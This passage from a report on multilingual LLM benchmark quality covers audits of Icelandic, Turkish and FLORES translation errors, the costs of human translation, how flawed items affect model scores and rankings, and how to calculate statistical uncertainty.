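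| MultiWikiQA | Written by a model | 250 of 5,004 | 0.71 (0.66–0.77) | Under half valid |
| IcelandicQA | Written by a model, corrected by people | 200 of 2,000 | 0.54 (0.39–0.68) | Much better than MultiWikiQA |
| Belebele | Human-translated, according to its makers | 90 of 900 | 0.49 (0.36–0.63) | Surprisingly few valid items |
| WinoGrande | Human-translated and localised | 109 of 1,088 | 0.54 (0.36–0.72) | None severely flawed |
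| NQiI | Questions by Icelandic speakers | 213 of 2,132 | 0.73 (0.66–0.79) | Some answers do not fit their questions |
| ScaLA | Real sentences, some altered by a program | 102 of 1,024 | 0.52 (0.36–0.67) | Some labels wrong |
| IceEC | Proofread texts | 250 of 58,239 | 0.63 (0.55–0.71) | Corrections of style count as grammar errors |
| GED | Proofread texts | 20 of 200 | 0.74 (0.14–1.00) | Apparently limited to relevant errors |

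In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Annotators found no valid items among 250 from the Icelandic version, so at most about 1.2% of the whole version is likely to be valid. Agreement between annotators was low, but this does not weaken the result because they disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed. Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend discarding the test.

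The worst tests influence public rankings less than the table might suggest. The language-technology company Miðeind leaves HellaSwag off its leaderboard. EuroEval, a European leaderboard, treats HellaSwag, MMLU, MultiWikiQA and its version of ARC as "unofficial", which apparently means it does not publish their results. But its software still includes them, so developers can use them in their own tests.

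The two Icelandic versions of ARC, the American science test, show how much the translation process matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both, but in samples of 112 items each, 55% of Miðeind's items were valid compared with 20% of EuroEval's. That gap is too large to be due to chance. EuroEval's version contains half-translated questions, and one item consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. A simple program would have caught that item, but nobody seems to have filtered the file before its release.

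Claude's general translation quality would not have predicted either figure. In a 2024 translation contest, judges gave its translations into Icelandic 81.9 points out of 100 and human translators 93.1. That score measures how well a translation preserves meaning and grammar, but a single wrong term can invalidate a test item, so a translator with 82 points may still produce far fewer than 82% valid items.

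The clearest evidence that human checks improve a benchmark comes from comparing MultiWikiQA with IcelandicQA. Both consist of questions that a model wrote mainly from Icelandic Wikipedia. *WikiQA-IS* (Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how people verified and corrected the model's drafts for IcelandicQA. IcelandicQA still has some errors but is much better than MultiWikiQA. The two projects used different models, so the corrections may not account for the whole difference.

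Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* describes its version of WinoGrande as human-translated and localised. None of the 109 sampled items was severely flawed, so the share of such items in the whole test is probably below 3%. The Belebele paper also describes its benchmark as human-translated, but Belebele did much worse, and one of its items translates the country Turkey as the bird.

### Grammar tests built without native speakers

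ScaLA tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in several Germanic languages. A program takes real sentences and corrupts some of them by deleting a word or swapping two adjacent words. The developers checked only a sample of the Danish data to confirm that the corrupted sentences were ungrammatical.

This method sometimes fails in Icelandic. One sentence mentions the proportion of small fishing boats "in this bill". The program deleted the word for "bill" to make the sentence ungrammatical, but the sentence is still correct without it, so a model that judges it correct loses a point.

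Most of the Icelandic sentences come from transcripts of parliamentary speeches, which contain notes such as *Forseti hringir* ("Speaker rings") when an MP's time is up. These notes sometimes interrupt a sentence that the test labels as correct. In one case, the program swapped the two words of the note. An Icelandic speaker would probably have noticed the problem after reading a few dozen items.

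IceEC comes from a collection of texts in which proofreaders marked errors of grammar, spelling, vocabulary, style and coherence. EuroEval treats any corrected sentence as originally ungrammatical, but 39 of the 250 sampled items had style corrections. Miðeind's GED test uses the same collection and seems to select only the relevant types of error.

Native speakers wrote or proofread the texts behind all three tests. The errors arose when other people turned the texts into benchmarks, so a team needs native speakers at this stage too.

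Ingimundarson and colleagues also criticise GAMBIT+, a test of gender bias in programs that assess translations. It needs pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of an occupation, such as *il professore* and *la professoressa* in Italian. Icelandic rarely has such pairs. Of 394 occupation terms in an earlier study, 381 were masculine, and speakers generally use the masculine terms for people of any gender. Claude invented feminine forms to fill the gaps. For a nuclear power plant operator, it invented a term, used it in both versions and added "(fem.)" to one. Bias measurements based on such pairs may partly reflect how assessment programs react to words that don't exist.

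### Limits of the Icelandic audit

The annotators knew which benchmarks were machine-made and were writing a paper about flawed benchmarks, and either fact could have made them stricter. An item could also receive the worst label for being clearly machine-translated, even if a reader could answer it, so part of the gap between human-made and machine-made tests may come from how that label was defined. A fairer audit would mix items from all the benchmarks and hide the source of each item.

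The smallest samples give only a rough estimate of the share of flawed items. If 2 of the 28 MMLU items were valid, the share of valid items in the whole test could be from about 1% to 24%. Agreement was also weak for three of the machine-translated tests, so another group might distinguish flawed from severely flawed items differently. The labels don't separate factual errors from linguistic ones, although a wrong answer key does more damage than an awkward phrase.

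The paper leaves out two datasets that its authors helped create, which avoids one conflict of interest but makes the comparison less complete. Still, strictness alone could hardly explain why all three annotators rejected every HellaSwag item. The finding that unchecked machine translation produced very bad Icelandic tests seems solid, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### Seventeen Turkish datasets

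A larger audit found more mixed results. *Evaluating the Quality of Benchmark Datasets for Low-Resource Languages* (Cengiz, Sever et al., 2025) examined 17 widely used Turkish datasets. Thirty-one annotators, mostly undergraduates, checked 100 random items from each dataset. Three annotators judged each item, and the majority decided whether it met each of six criteria: a correct answer, grammar, coherence, fluency, technical terms and fit with Turkish culture. A dataset passed a criterion if at least 90% of its items did.

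| Criteria passed | Datasets |
|---|---|
| All six | MMLU-Pro-TR (machine-translated with human oversight), XCOPA (human-translated), WikiANN (Turkish Wikipedia), two tests from Turkish WikiHow |
| Some | XQuAD, XNLI, MKQA and Belebele (all human-translated), STSb-TR (machine-translated), OffensEval (Turkish tweets), four others |
| None | Two other tests from Turkish WikiHow |

Cengiz and colleagues report that 70% of the datasets (12 of 17) failed their standard by missing at least one criterion. They also write that the datasets did not satisfy 85% of the criteria. This seems to refer to the five of six criteria that too many datasets failed, not to the share of bad items.

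The standard is strict for samples of 100. If 93% of a dataset's items meet each criterion and the criteria are independent, a sample will still miss the 90% mark on at least one criterion about 44% of the time. The grammar criterion also penalises natural writing. OffensEval did very badly on grammar, but it consists of tweets, and a test of offensive tweets should contain the Turkish that people write on social media.

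A machine translation with human oversight met all the criteria, while four human translations met only some. This may be partly because Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the machine translation and Turkish has much more digital text than Icelandic. The annotators may also have been lenient. Their guidelines required them to reject foreign legal systems and units such as feet, yet they accepted an exam translated from English as culturally appropriate. Three language models judged the same items, and their majority agreed with the human majority on only 16% of the cultural labels, which could mean that the models were too strict or the annotators too generous.

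*TabiBERT* (2025) cites the audit as one reason for building a new Turkish benchmark from datasets whose labels its makers had reviewed.

### Native speakers recheck FLORES

FLORES, a collection of English sentences translated into more than 200 languages, is a good case for checking the label "human-translated". Belebele takes its reading passages from FLORES, so errors in FLORES can carry over. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) states that people made the translations and that each language needed a quality score above 90%.

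Later checks found many errors. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) reports that a linguist who read part of the Yorùbá data found misspellings, inconsistent spellings and wrong tone marks. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had native speakers correct the public sentences in Hausa and three South African languages. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had one native speaker per language check the first 50 sentences in four more languages.

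| Study | Language | Sentences | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | Hausa, development set | 997 | 63.4% |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | Hausa, test set | 1,012 | 6.9% |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | isiZulu, both sets | 2,009 | 20.7% |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | Xitsonga, test set | 1,012 | 8.2% |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | Northern Sotho, both sets | 2,009 | 6.4% |
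| Taguchi and colleagues | Japanese | 50 | 32% |
| Taguchi and colleagues | Asante Twi | 50 | 46% |
| Taguchi and colleagues | South Azerbaijani | 50 | 76% |
| Taguchi and colleagues | Jinghpaw | 50 | 98% |

Some of the errors change the meaning completely. In one sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up, but in the Jinghpaw translation, people are told to tidy the houses that block the way. In isiZulu, the London street Whitehall became a white wall. The Hausa version has a word-for-word translation of the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that much of the Hausa text was machine-translated, because several wrong word choices match those of Google Translate.

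The percentages depend partly on how strict the checkers were. In Hausa, they corrected 63.4% of one set and 6.9% of the other, but made heavier changes per sentence in the second, possibly because they repaired only the worst sentences. In South Azerbaijani, many of the errors involve an invisible character that separates letters. Spelling varies among writers, but the annotator strongly preferred one convention.

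Taguchi and colleagues also calculated quality scores by giving each sentence 3 points if it was correct, 2 for a minor error, 1 for a major one and 0 for a critical one, then dividing the total by the maximum. Japanese scored 76%, Asante Twi 70%, South Azerbaijani 64% and Jinghpaw 40%. These scores do not prove that the translations missed the original 90% standard, because FLORES did not explain its own formula in detail. By a second formula, which counts errors per word, Asante Twi scored 94% and the other three scored below 90%.

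The label "human-translated" is therefore not reliable evidence of quality by itself, because translators asked to work by hand may have used a machine anyway or lacked the words for a technical subject. The Jinghpaw annotator, for example, knew of no accepted term for a pit stop in motor racing. A published audit of a sample in the language concerned, with the number of items checked and the kinds of errors found, is more useful evidence.

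### What human work costs

Few projects publish their expenses, but Alhanai and colleagues list theirs in detail:

| Work | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Translating three medical sections of MMLU | $11,232 | 15 days in total |
| Translating WinoGrande | $15,126 | 3–9 days per language |
| Correcting the WinoGrande translations | $9,179 | 4–9 days per language |
| Rating quality and cultural fit | $4,681 | 3–8 days per language |
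| Total | $40,219 | |

This comes to about $5,000 per language for 4,362 items. A WinoGrande item cost about $1 in each language, and almost half of that went to checking. Medical questions cost nearly twice as much per item because they are longer and the team hired a professional firm with medical experience.

These prices are low for several reasons. WinoGrande sentences average only 20 words, and the freelancers could use machine translation if they corrected the output, so some of the work was post-editing rather than translation. The total also leaves out the researchers' own time. The correctors changed 4.9% of the items in Sesotho and 65.3% in Shona, which suggests that some languages will need more checking than others.

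Writing new items takes longer than translating short sentences. The following budget is invented, but its assumptions are easy to replace with figures from a pilot:

| Work | Items | Minutes per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 500 | 15 | 125 |
| Two independent reviews | 500 | 2 × 5 | 83 |
| Revising a fifth of the items | 100 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | | | 225 |

This would cost £1,800 at the Javanese contributor's rate of £8 an hour, or £5,625 at £25 an hour. If half of the items needed revision, the work would take only 25 more hours. These figures exclude recruitment, training, adjudication and a final audit.

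The same invented times can help a team decide whether to start from machine-made items. A new item takes 27 minutes on average. Reviewing an existing item takes 10 minutes, so if the team keeps only the valid ones, each usable item takes 10 minutes divided by the valid share. That is 18 minutes for Miðeind's ARC, where 55% of items are valid, and 50 minutes for EuroEval's, where 20% are. Reviewing saves time only if more than about 37% of the items are valid. The two groups in *Global PIQA* that counted their model-written drafts kept a much smaller share. A team can check 50 items first to estimate whether a dataset is above that threshold.

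Writing all 1.22 million MultiWikiQA items by hand would take about 550,000 hours, or roughly 300 years of full-time work for one person. But few users need 5,000 items per language. A checked set of 500 items in each of 306 languages would take about 69,000 hours and cost about £550,000 at £8 an hour. A large company or foundation could afford that, though finding the people would be harder than funding the work. Alhanai and colleagues had trouble recruiting experienced translators even for Shona and Setswana, and could not fully control which dialects their translators spoke.

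## Measuring how translation and errors change scores

An audit counts the flawed items in a benchmark. A buyer also needs to know how much those items change each model's score, and whether fixing them would change which model ranks first. The expected effect can be worked out with simple arithmetic. Several studies have also compared scores on better and worse translations, but their results conflict even on whether machine translation lowers or raises scores.

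### Unanswerable items

Suppose that a share f of the items is flawed, and that a model's accuracy is a on the sound items and b on the flawed ones. Its score is then:

score = (1 − f) × a + f × b

Suppose f is 20%, about the share estimated above for the Indian benchmark of October 2026. If the flawed items have four options and are so garbled that every model has to guess, b is 25%. A model with 90% accuracy on the sound items then scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25 = 77%, and a model with 80% accuracy scores 69%. Both look worse than they are. The better model still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 8.

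The order changes only if the weaker model does better on the flawed items. To overturn a 10-point lead in this example, it would have to score more than 40 points higher on them, because 0.2 × 40 = 0.8 × 10. For a 2-point lead, anything over 8 points is enough, so flawed items threaten close rankings more than clear ones. The weaker model could gain this advantage if it has memorized the English originals and can guess what a garbled question meant.

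### Wrong answer keys

A wrong key does more damage than a garbled question, because a model that knows the answer loses the point. With four options, a model gets the point only if it makes a mistake and that mistake happens to match the key. If mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the chance of this is (1 − a) ÷ 3. When a share k of the keys is wrong, the formula becomes:

score = (1 − k) × a + k × (1 − a) ÷ 3

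On the items with wrong keys, the 90% model scores 3.3% and the 80% model scores 6.7%, so the weaker model does better there.

| Test | Better model | Weaker model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 |
| 5% wrong keys, four options | 85.7% | 76.3% | 9.3 |
| 20% garbled items, four options | 77.0% | 69.0% | 8.0 |
| 20% wrong keys, four options | 72.7% | 65.3% | 7.3 |
| 20% wrong keys, two options | 74.0% | 68.0% | 6.0 |

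Wrong answer keys also limit how high a model can score if it wasn't trained on the test. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, so a score of 98% may be a sign of contamination.

### Translation errors in twenty European languages

Real errors vary in how much harm they do, so b has to be measured. Thellmann and colleagues measured it on EU20, a set of English tests machine-translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. They used 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (a school mathematics test) and collected 4,993 answers from eight open-weight models.

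Simply comparing accuracy on items with and without errors would be misleading. A long legal question is harder to translate than a short one and also harder to answer, so models would do worse on it even in a perfect translation. Thellmann and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the chance of a correct answer:

chance = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

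- T is 1 if the translation contains at least one error, and 0 otherwise.
- S is 1 if the English original already has a problem, such as a contradiction.
- E is 1 if the same model answered the English original correctly.
- C stands for fixed differences between languages, tests and models.

Including E removes much of the effect of difficulty. The researchers then estimated how many percentage points a model's chance of a correct answer falls, on average, when a translation contains an error. Four language models and the translation-quality program xCOMET-XXL marked the errors separately. The table gives the change for each, with 95% intervals in brackets.

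| Who marked the errors | All items | Items the model solved in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −6.8 (−10.6 to −3.1) | −9.0 (−13.4 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o mini | −6.7 (−10.4 to −3.2) | −9.6 (−14.1 to −5.5) |
| Llama 4 | −7.5 (−12.5 to −2.7) | −10.7 (−16.6 to −4.9) |
| Mistral Large | −5.6 (−9.5 to −1.7) | −6.1 (−10.3 to −1.9) |
| xCOMET-XXL | −4.6 (−9.1 to 0.0) | −6.2 (−10.9 to −1.6) |

Based on the language models' markings, an error lowers scores by about 6 to 8 points. The drop is larger on items a model solved in English, because a model that failed an item in English can hardly score lower on the translation.

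The loss of 7 points is much smaller than the 65 points that the better model lost on each garbled item in the example above, because it is an average over all errors and most errors leave the question answerable. A few ruin the question. In one French medical question, a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts becomes a female patient halfway through, which changes the diagnosis.

GPT-5.2 marked errors in the translations behind 63% of the answers, so the overall loss is about 0.63 × 6.8, or 4.3 points. The models answered 73% of the questions correctly in English and 59% in translation, so marked errors would explain about 4 points of the 14-point gap. The rest could come from weaker language skills, unnatural wording or errors that GPT-5.2 missed.

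The 4.3-point figure may be too high. When Thellmann and colleagues used the same regression to predict each model's score on error-free translations, the predicted gain was between about 1 and 4.6 points, depending on the model and on who marked the errors. With GPT-5.2's markings, it was a little over 2 points.

The study is also correlational. Nobody corrected the translations and reran the models, so some other property of the items could explain part of the loss. But GPT-5.2 missed more than half of the passages that professional translators marked. If its mistakes are random, some flawed items ended up in the error-free group, and the true loss per flawed item is larger than the estimate.

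The predicted ranking of the models on error-free translations was almost identical to the real one (Spearman correlation 0.9995). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equation has a single β₁ for all eight models. It therefore assumes that an error lowers each model's score about equally, and can hardly change their order. A fairer test would estimate the effect of errors separately for each model.

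In a 2024 study that preceded this work, Plaza and colleagues inspected a small sample of a Spanish MMLU by hand. According to Thellmann and colleagues, the study found that mistranslations lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 6–13% and were directly linked to up to 60% of its failures.

### Human translators and Google Translate

A more direct approach is to translate the same questions twice. Hupkes and Bogoychev did this for their benchmark of local knowledge, once with human translators and once with Google Translate. Each of the 11 models had a higher average score on the human translations, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. The difference was smallest for the chat version of Qwen 2.5, which answered almost nothing correctly with either translation, and largest for Llama 3.1 405B.

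Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that some of the machine translations were unanswerable. Scores fell by fairly similar amounts across models, so the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Three pairs of models ranked next to each other swapped places, but the scores in each pair had already been too close to rank reliably.

Scores for individual languages changed much more. In a single language, a model scored anywhere from 10 points lower to 22 points higher on the human translation than on the machine translation. In Russian, Swedish and Urdu, the models did better on average with Google's translations. Each of these comparisons used only 250 questions, so some of the variation is chance. But a developer who used machine translations to find a model's weakest language could easily pick the wrong one.

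### Local questions and translated English ones

Questions translated from English also keep their English subject matter. Hupkes and Bogoychev measured this with the "locality effect", the difference between a model's score on questions written for a language and its score on English questions translated into that language. Their paper defines the sign in two opposite ways. This report uses the local score minus the translated score, because only that definition fits the paper's statement that the ranking of the models stays the same.

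For GPT-4o, the effect ranged from −22 to +14 points depending on the language, and for Llama 3.1 405B from −13 to +17. Averaged over all the languages, it was at most 3.3 points in either direction for any model. A test of translated English questions would thus have ranked the models in the same order, but it would have measured their performance in individual languages poorly.

Part of this variation comes from differences in question difficulty rather than translation, because each language has its own set of local questions. Tagalog had the second-highest average score among the 31 languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev think its question writers probably asked simpler questions. The locality effect shows that the two kinds of test give different results about which languages are hard, but it can't show which results are right.

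### Post-editing in Latvian and Giriama

The benefit of correcting a machine translation depends on how bad the translation was. *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 112 MMLU questions in Latvian and in Giriama, a Bantu language of coastal Kenya. The machine translations into Giriama were unusable. Human editing of the Latvian ones raised scores slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Etori and colleagues suggest that machine translation may be good enough for comparing models in a language like Latvian.

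With 112 questions, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points, so it doesn't show that editing is useless. A larger version of the study, with 500 questions and eight models, helps explain why the effect might be small. *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example question about what kind of ocean Columbus sailed according to the nursery rhyme. The machine translation put the options in the wrong grammatical case, and the editor changed *zils* ("blue") to *zilu*. A Latvian reader would notice the mistake at once, but a model that knows the English rhyme can answer either version.

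After editing, about 6% of the items still had Latvian translations that mixed up options such as "Not wrong, wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong". According to the larger version, these errors widened the gap between English and Latvian by 2%. If that means 2 percentage points, accuracy on the affected items fell by about 33 points on average (2 ÷ 0.06), nearly five times the average drop for an error in EU20. A team with little time for editing should therefore look first for errors that merge or swap the options.

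### LLM translations that score higher than human ones

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) found that the better translation produced the lower score, unlike the results described so far. It tested 25 open-weight decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability for each answer option. The models answered the same questions in English, in the published human translation and in a new LLM translation. The questions came from Belebele in 13 languages and from XNLI in 10, with 100 items per test and language.

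Average accuracy was higher on the LLM translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The table shows average accuracy in percent for some of the languages.

| Language | Belebele, human | Belebele, LLM | XNLI, human | XNLI, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 98.8 | 99.0 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Spanish | 98.4 | 98.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| Arabic | 97.6 | 98.0 | 78.2 | 87.9 |
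| Swahili | 95.0 | 98.1 | 80.0 | 84.4 |
| Thai | 90.4 | 97.8 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Hindi | 90.2 | 97.6 | 78.3 | 88.2 |
| Tamil | 83.5 | 92.6 | – | – |
| Average of all languages | 94.1 | 97.7 | 81.2 | 87.1 |

The models scored 98.8% on Belebele and 91.2% on XNLI in English. On Belebele, the average gap between English and the other languages was 4.7 points with the human translations and 1.1 with the LLM translations. On XNLI, the gap was 10.0 points with the human translations and 4.1 with the LLM translations. A researcher who used only the LLM translations would conclude that these models are nearly as good in other languages as in English.

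The 23 results are not fully independent, because a single LLM translated the same English questions into every language and all 25 models derive from three base models. But the effect is large in several languages, and it fits a 2024 study by Choenni and colleagues, which Thellmann and colleagues cite, in which machine-translated tests sometimes overestimated models' performance, especially in low-resource languages.

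### Familiar wording or human errors

Du and colleagues suggest that LLM translations stay close to the English wording and so are easier for models that learned mostly from English. Another possibility is that the human translations contain errors. The study tested neither explanation, but its figures and the earlier audits provide some evidence on both.

Errors could explain the results only if many of them were serious. If a serious error in Belebele forces models to guess among four answers, about 5% of the items would need one to lower the average from 97.7% to 94.1% (3.6 ÷ 72.7). In Tamil, about 13% would. Ordinary errors, at a loss of 7 points per affected item, could not explain the 9-point drop in Tamil even if every item had one.

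A share of 5% is plausible, given how many errors native speakers found in FLORES, the source of Belebele's passages, although many of those errors would not ruin a reading question. In XNLI, a translation can make the answer key wrong, as in the Chinese example of "sitting upright". If wrong keys are the whole explanation, about 6% of the French items must have them. Conneau and colleagues found a difference of only 2 points between English and French in their own check, but with 100 examples per language, the true difference could well be 6.

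On the LLM versions of Belebele, the models score 98.0% in Arabic and 97.6% in Hindi, so they seem to read both languages equally well. On the human versions, they score 97.6% in Arabic and 90.2% in Hindi, so something about the human Hindi translation in particular must make it harder. It may contain more errors, or its translators may have chosen rarer or more formal words. If the models generally do better with English-like wording, that would explain the difference only if the Hindi translators had departed much further from the English than the Arabic translators did.

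The LLM may also have made some items easier. Language models sometimes correct a faulty item while translating it, and may also make the relation between two sentences clearer than in the original.

Native speakers could settle the question by answering both the human and LLM translations without the answer key. If they also do better on the LLM version, the human translation has errors. If they do equally well on both and only the models' scores differ, the cause is the wording. A check that takes less work is to have native speakers mark the items that are correct in both versions and recalculate the models' scores on only those items.

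Until somebody does this, the human versions, if native speakers have checked them, are the safer basis for estimating how far models' scores fall below their English scores. If the LLM's wording is easier for models than what people write, scores on the LLM version will understate that gap. A human version full of errors would overstate it, but native speakers can correct the errors.

### A Greek test that favoured some models

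If every model's score rises or falls by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same. In an experiment from August 2026, some of the models had a connection to the translator. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 to reason in Greek, using worked solutions written mostly by commercial models from a single family. One of those commercial models also translated 1,095 GSM8K problems into Greek for the test. As a check, the team included 250 other GSM8K problems that a Greek research institute had translated by hand.

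| Version of Qwen3.6 | Human-translated problems | Machine-translated problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 90.7% | −4.9 |
| Trained on about 16,000 solutions | 94.0% | 95.1% | +1.1 |
| Trained on about 59,000 solutions | 93.6% | 95.3% | +1.7 |
| Trained on solutions, then on general text too | 87.6% | 90.4% | +2.8 |

The original model ranks first on the human translations and third on the machine translations. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the trained versions had adapted to the translating model's style of Greek, while the original had not. Searching the training data for test problems would not reveal this advantage, because the problems are new.

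The two sets contain different problems, but harder problems in the machine-translated set would not by themselves explain the results, because they would have lowered every model's score and the trained versions scored higher on that set. The original model's lead on the human set is much less certain, because 1.6 points is only 4 problems out of 250. Repeating one training run with a different random seed also changed the average result on a wider Greek test by as much as 7.7 points, so small differences between single training runs are weak evidence. The strongest evidence is that the original model lost 4.9 points while the three trained versions all gained. A better experiment would give all the models the same problems in both translations.

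The scoring program was also biased against models that write numbers in the Greek format, which a Greek user would want. Greek speakers write 17,500 as 17.500, and the program read this as 17.5. One trained model lost only 5 correct answers out of 1,100 because of this mistake.

### Models that write and score their own tests

The advantage can be greater when a model creates the whole test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and each model scored the translations of the texts it had written. The table gives the average rank each model received, where lower is better and ties are possible.

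| Test by | Gemini's rank | GPT-4.1's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each model ranks itself first, so a buyer's choice would depend on which model made the test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative number means the model ranks itself higher than the others do. Gemini's self-bias is 1.22 − (1.51 + 1.46) ÷ 2, or about −0.26.

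To find out how much of the bias comes from writing the texts, they had a separate program, MetricX-QE, score the translations instead.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writes the texts and scores the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

For Claude, most of the bias comes from scoring. For GPT-4.1, most of it is already there when the model only writes the texts.

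The writing bias seems to come from the models' weak language skills. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's kept repeating the same phrases. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. When the three models wrote in English for translation into Aymara or Bemba, the self-bias almost disappeared. It was also smaller for more varied texts. For Gemini, it was −0.24 on the 50 most repetitive of the 200 texts and −0.17 on the 50 most varied. For GPT-4.1, it was −0.30 on the most repetitive and −0.20 on the most varied.

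In a second experiment, which used open-ended chat, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English and Korean but clearly favoured themselves in Bemba. GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.2 in all three languages, so self-bias does not always disappear in well-resourced languages.

The study has no independent measure of the true ranking, because it treats the other two models' judgments as the standard. It also didn't include multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without judging the quality of an answer. Using them would remove the scoring bias, but a model might still do better on questions it wrote. It would be unwise to use a reading test that Gemini wrote to choose between Gemini and its competitors without first trying some questions from another source.

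### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Versions compared | Effect on scores | Effect on the order of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thellmann and colleagues | DeepL translations with and without errors | 6 to 8 points lower with errors | Almost none, but the method largely assumes this |
| Hupkes and Bogoychev | Google Translate and human translation | 0.4 to 5.8 points lower with Google | Three swaps between neighbours |
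| Etori and colleagues | Latvian machine translation before and after editing | Slightly lower before editing, not significant | Not reported |
| Du and colleagues | LLM and human translation | 3.6 and 5.9 points higher with the LLM | Not reported |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | LLM and human translation of different problems | Lower for the original model, higher for the trained ones | The original falls from first to third |

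The translation system probably explains much of the disagreement. A weaker system makes errors that lower scores, while a recent LLM makes fewer and may also write in a way that suits other models. The same pattern appears across all the tests in the November 2026 study, where accuracy was 5.3 points lower than in English on machine translations by earlier dataset builders, 4.1 points lower on human translations and only 0.6 points lower on the new LLM translations. The comparison is rough because the three groups cover different tasks and languages. But the pattern also appears within PAWS-X, which tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy fell by 2.0 to 8.7 points in the four languages with human translations and by at most 1.5 points in the nine with LLM translations.

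The language affects the quality of both the human and the machine translation. People and LLMs both translate well into German and Spanish, and scores on the two versions hardly differ. In Giriama, the machine version was useless. For languages between these extremes, such as Hindi or Tamil, the human version may itself be poor, so a higher score on the machine version could mean either that the machine made fewer errors or that it made the questions too easy. The studies provide little evidence about languages as poorly resourced as Giriama, because the comparison needs a usable machine translation.

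How reliable the ranking is depends on which models are tested. The order barely changed among models with no connection to the translator. It did change when some models had trained on text from the translator's model family, and when models wrote and scored the test themselves. Companies often train new models on text generated by older ones, and outsiders may not know which, so such a connection can be hard to rule out.

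A team can use a small bridge set to test whether an LLM translator favours some models. The Kelmari ministry already plans to use 500 human-translated reading questions. It could have native speakers correct the human translations, have an LLM translate 100 of the same questions, and run every candidate model on both versions of those 100. If all the models gain about the same from the LLM version, the translator has probably not favoured any of them. If one model gains 10 points while the others gain 2, the ministry should leave LLM translations out of the ranking and find out whether that model is related to the translator. In either case, it should measure the gap between Kelmari and English on the corrected human version.

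## Calculating uncertainty and maintaining the benchmark

Even when every item is sound, a benchmark score is only an estimate, because the items are a sample of all the questions a team could have asked. Another 120 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score, and few teams report how different it might be. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% gave any statistics.

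### The standard error of an accuracy

A model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If its true accuracy is p, the variance of its score on one item is p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. On 100 items, this margin is 5.9 percentage points for a model with 90% accuracy and 9.6 points for one with 60%.

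The formula requires the true accuracy, which is unknown, so researchers substitute the observed score. This works badly on small tests. A model that answers all 100 items correctly gets a margin of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

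They recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods. It includes every value of p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from that p. Standard statistics software can compute it.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Simple 95% range | Wilson 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50.4–69.6% | 50.2–69.1% |
| 90 | 84.1–95.9% | 82.6–94.5% |
| 100 | 100–100% | 96.3–100% |

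The difference matters most for very high or very low scores.

### Variation between items and between runs

A language model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so its score also varies between runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation:

variance of the score = (V + R ÷ K) ÷ n

V measures how much the model's chance of success differs from item to item. R is the average variance between repeated answers to the same item, and K is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the part of the uncertainty that comes from R, while more items also reduce the part that comes from V.

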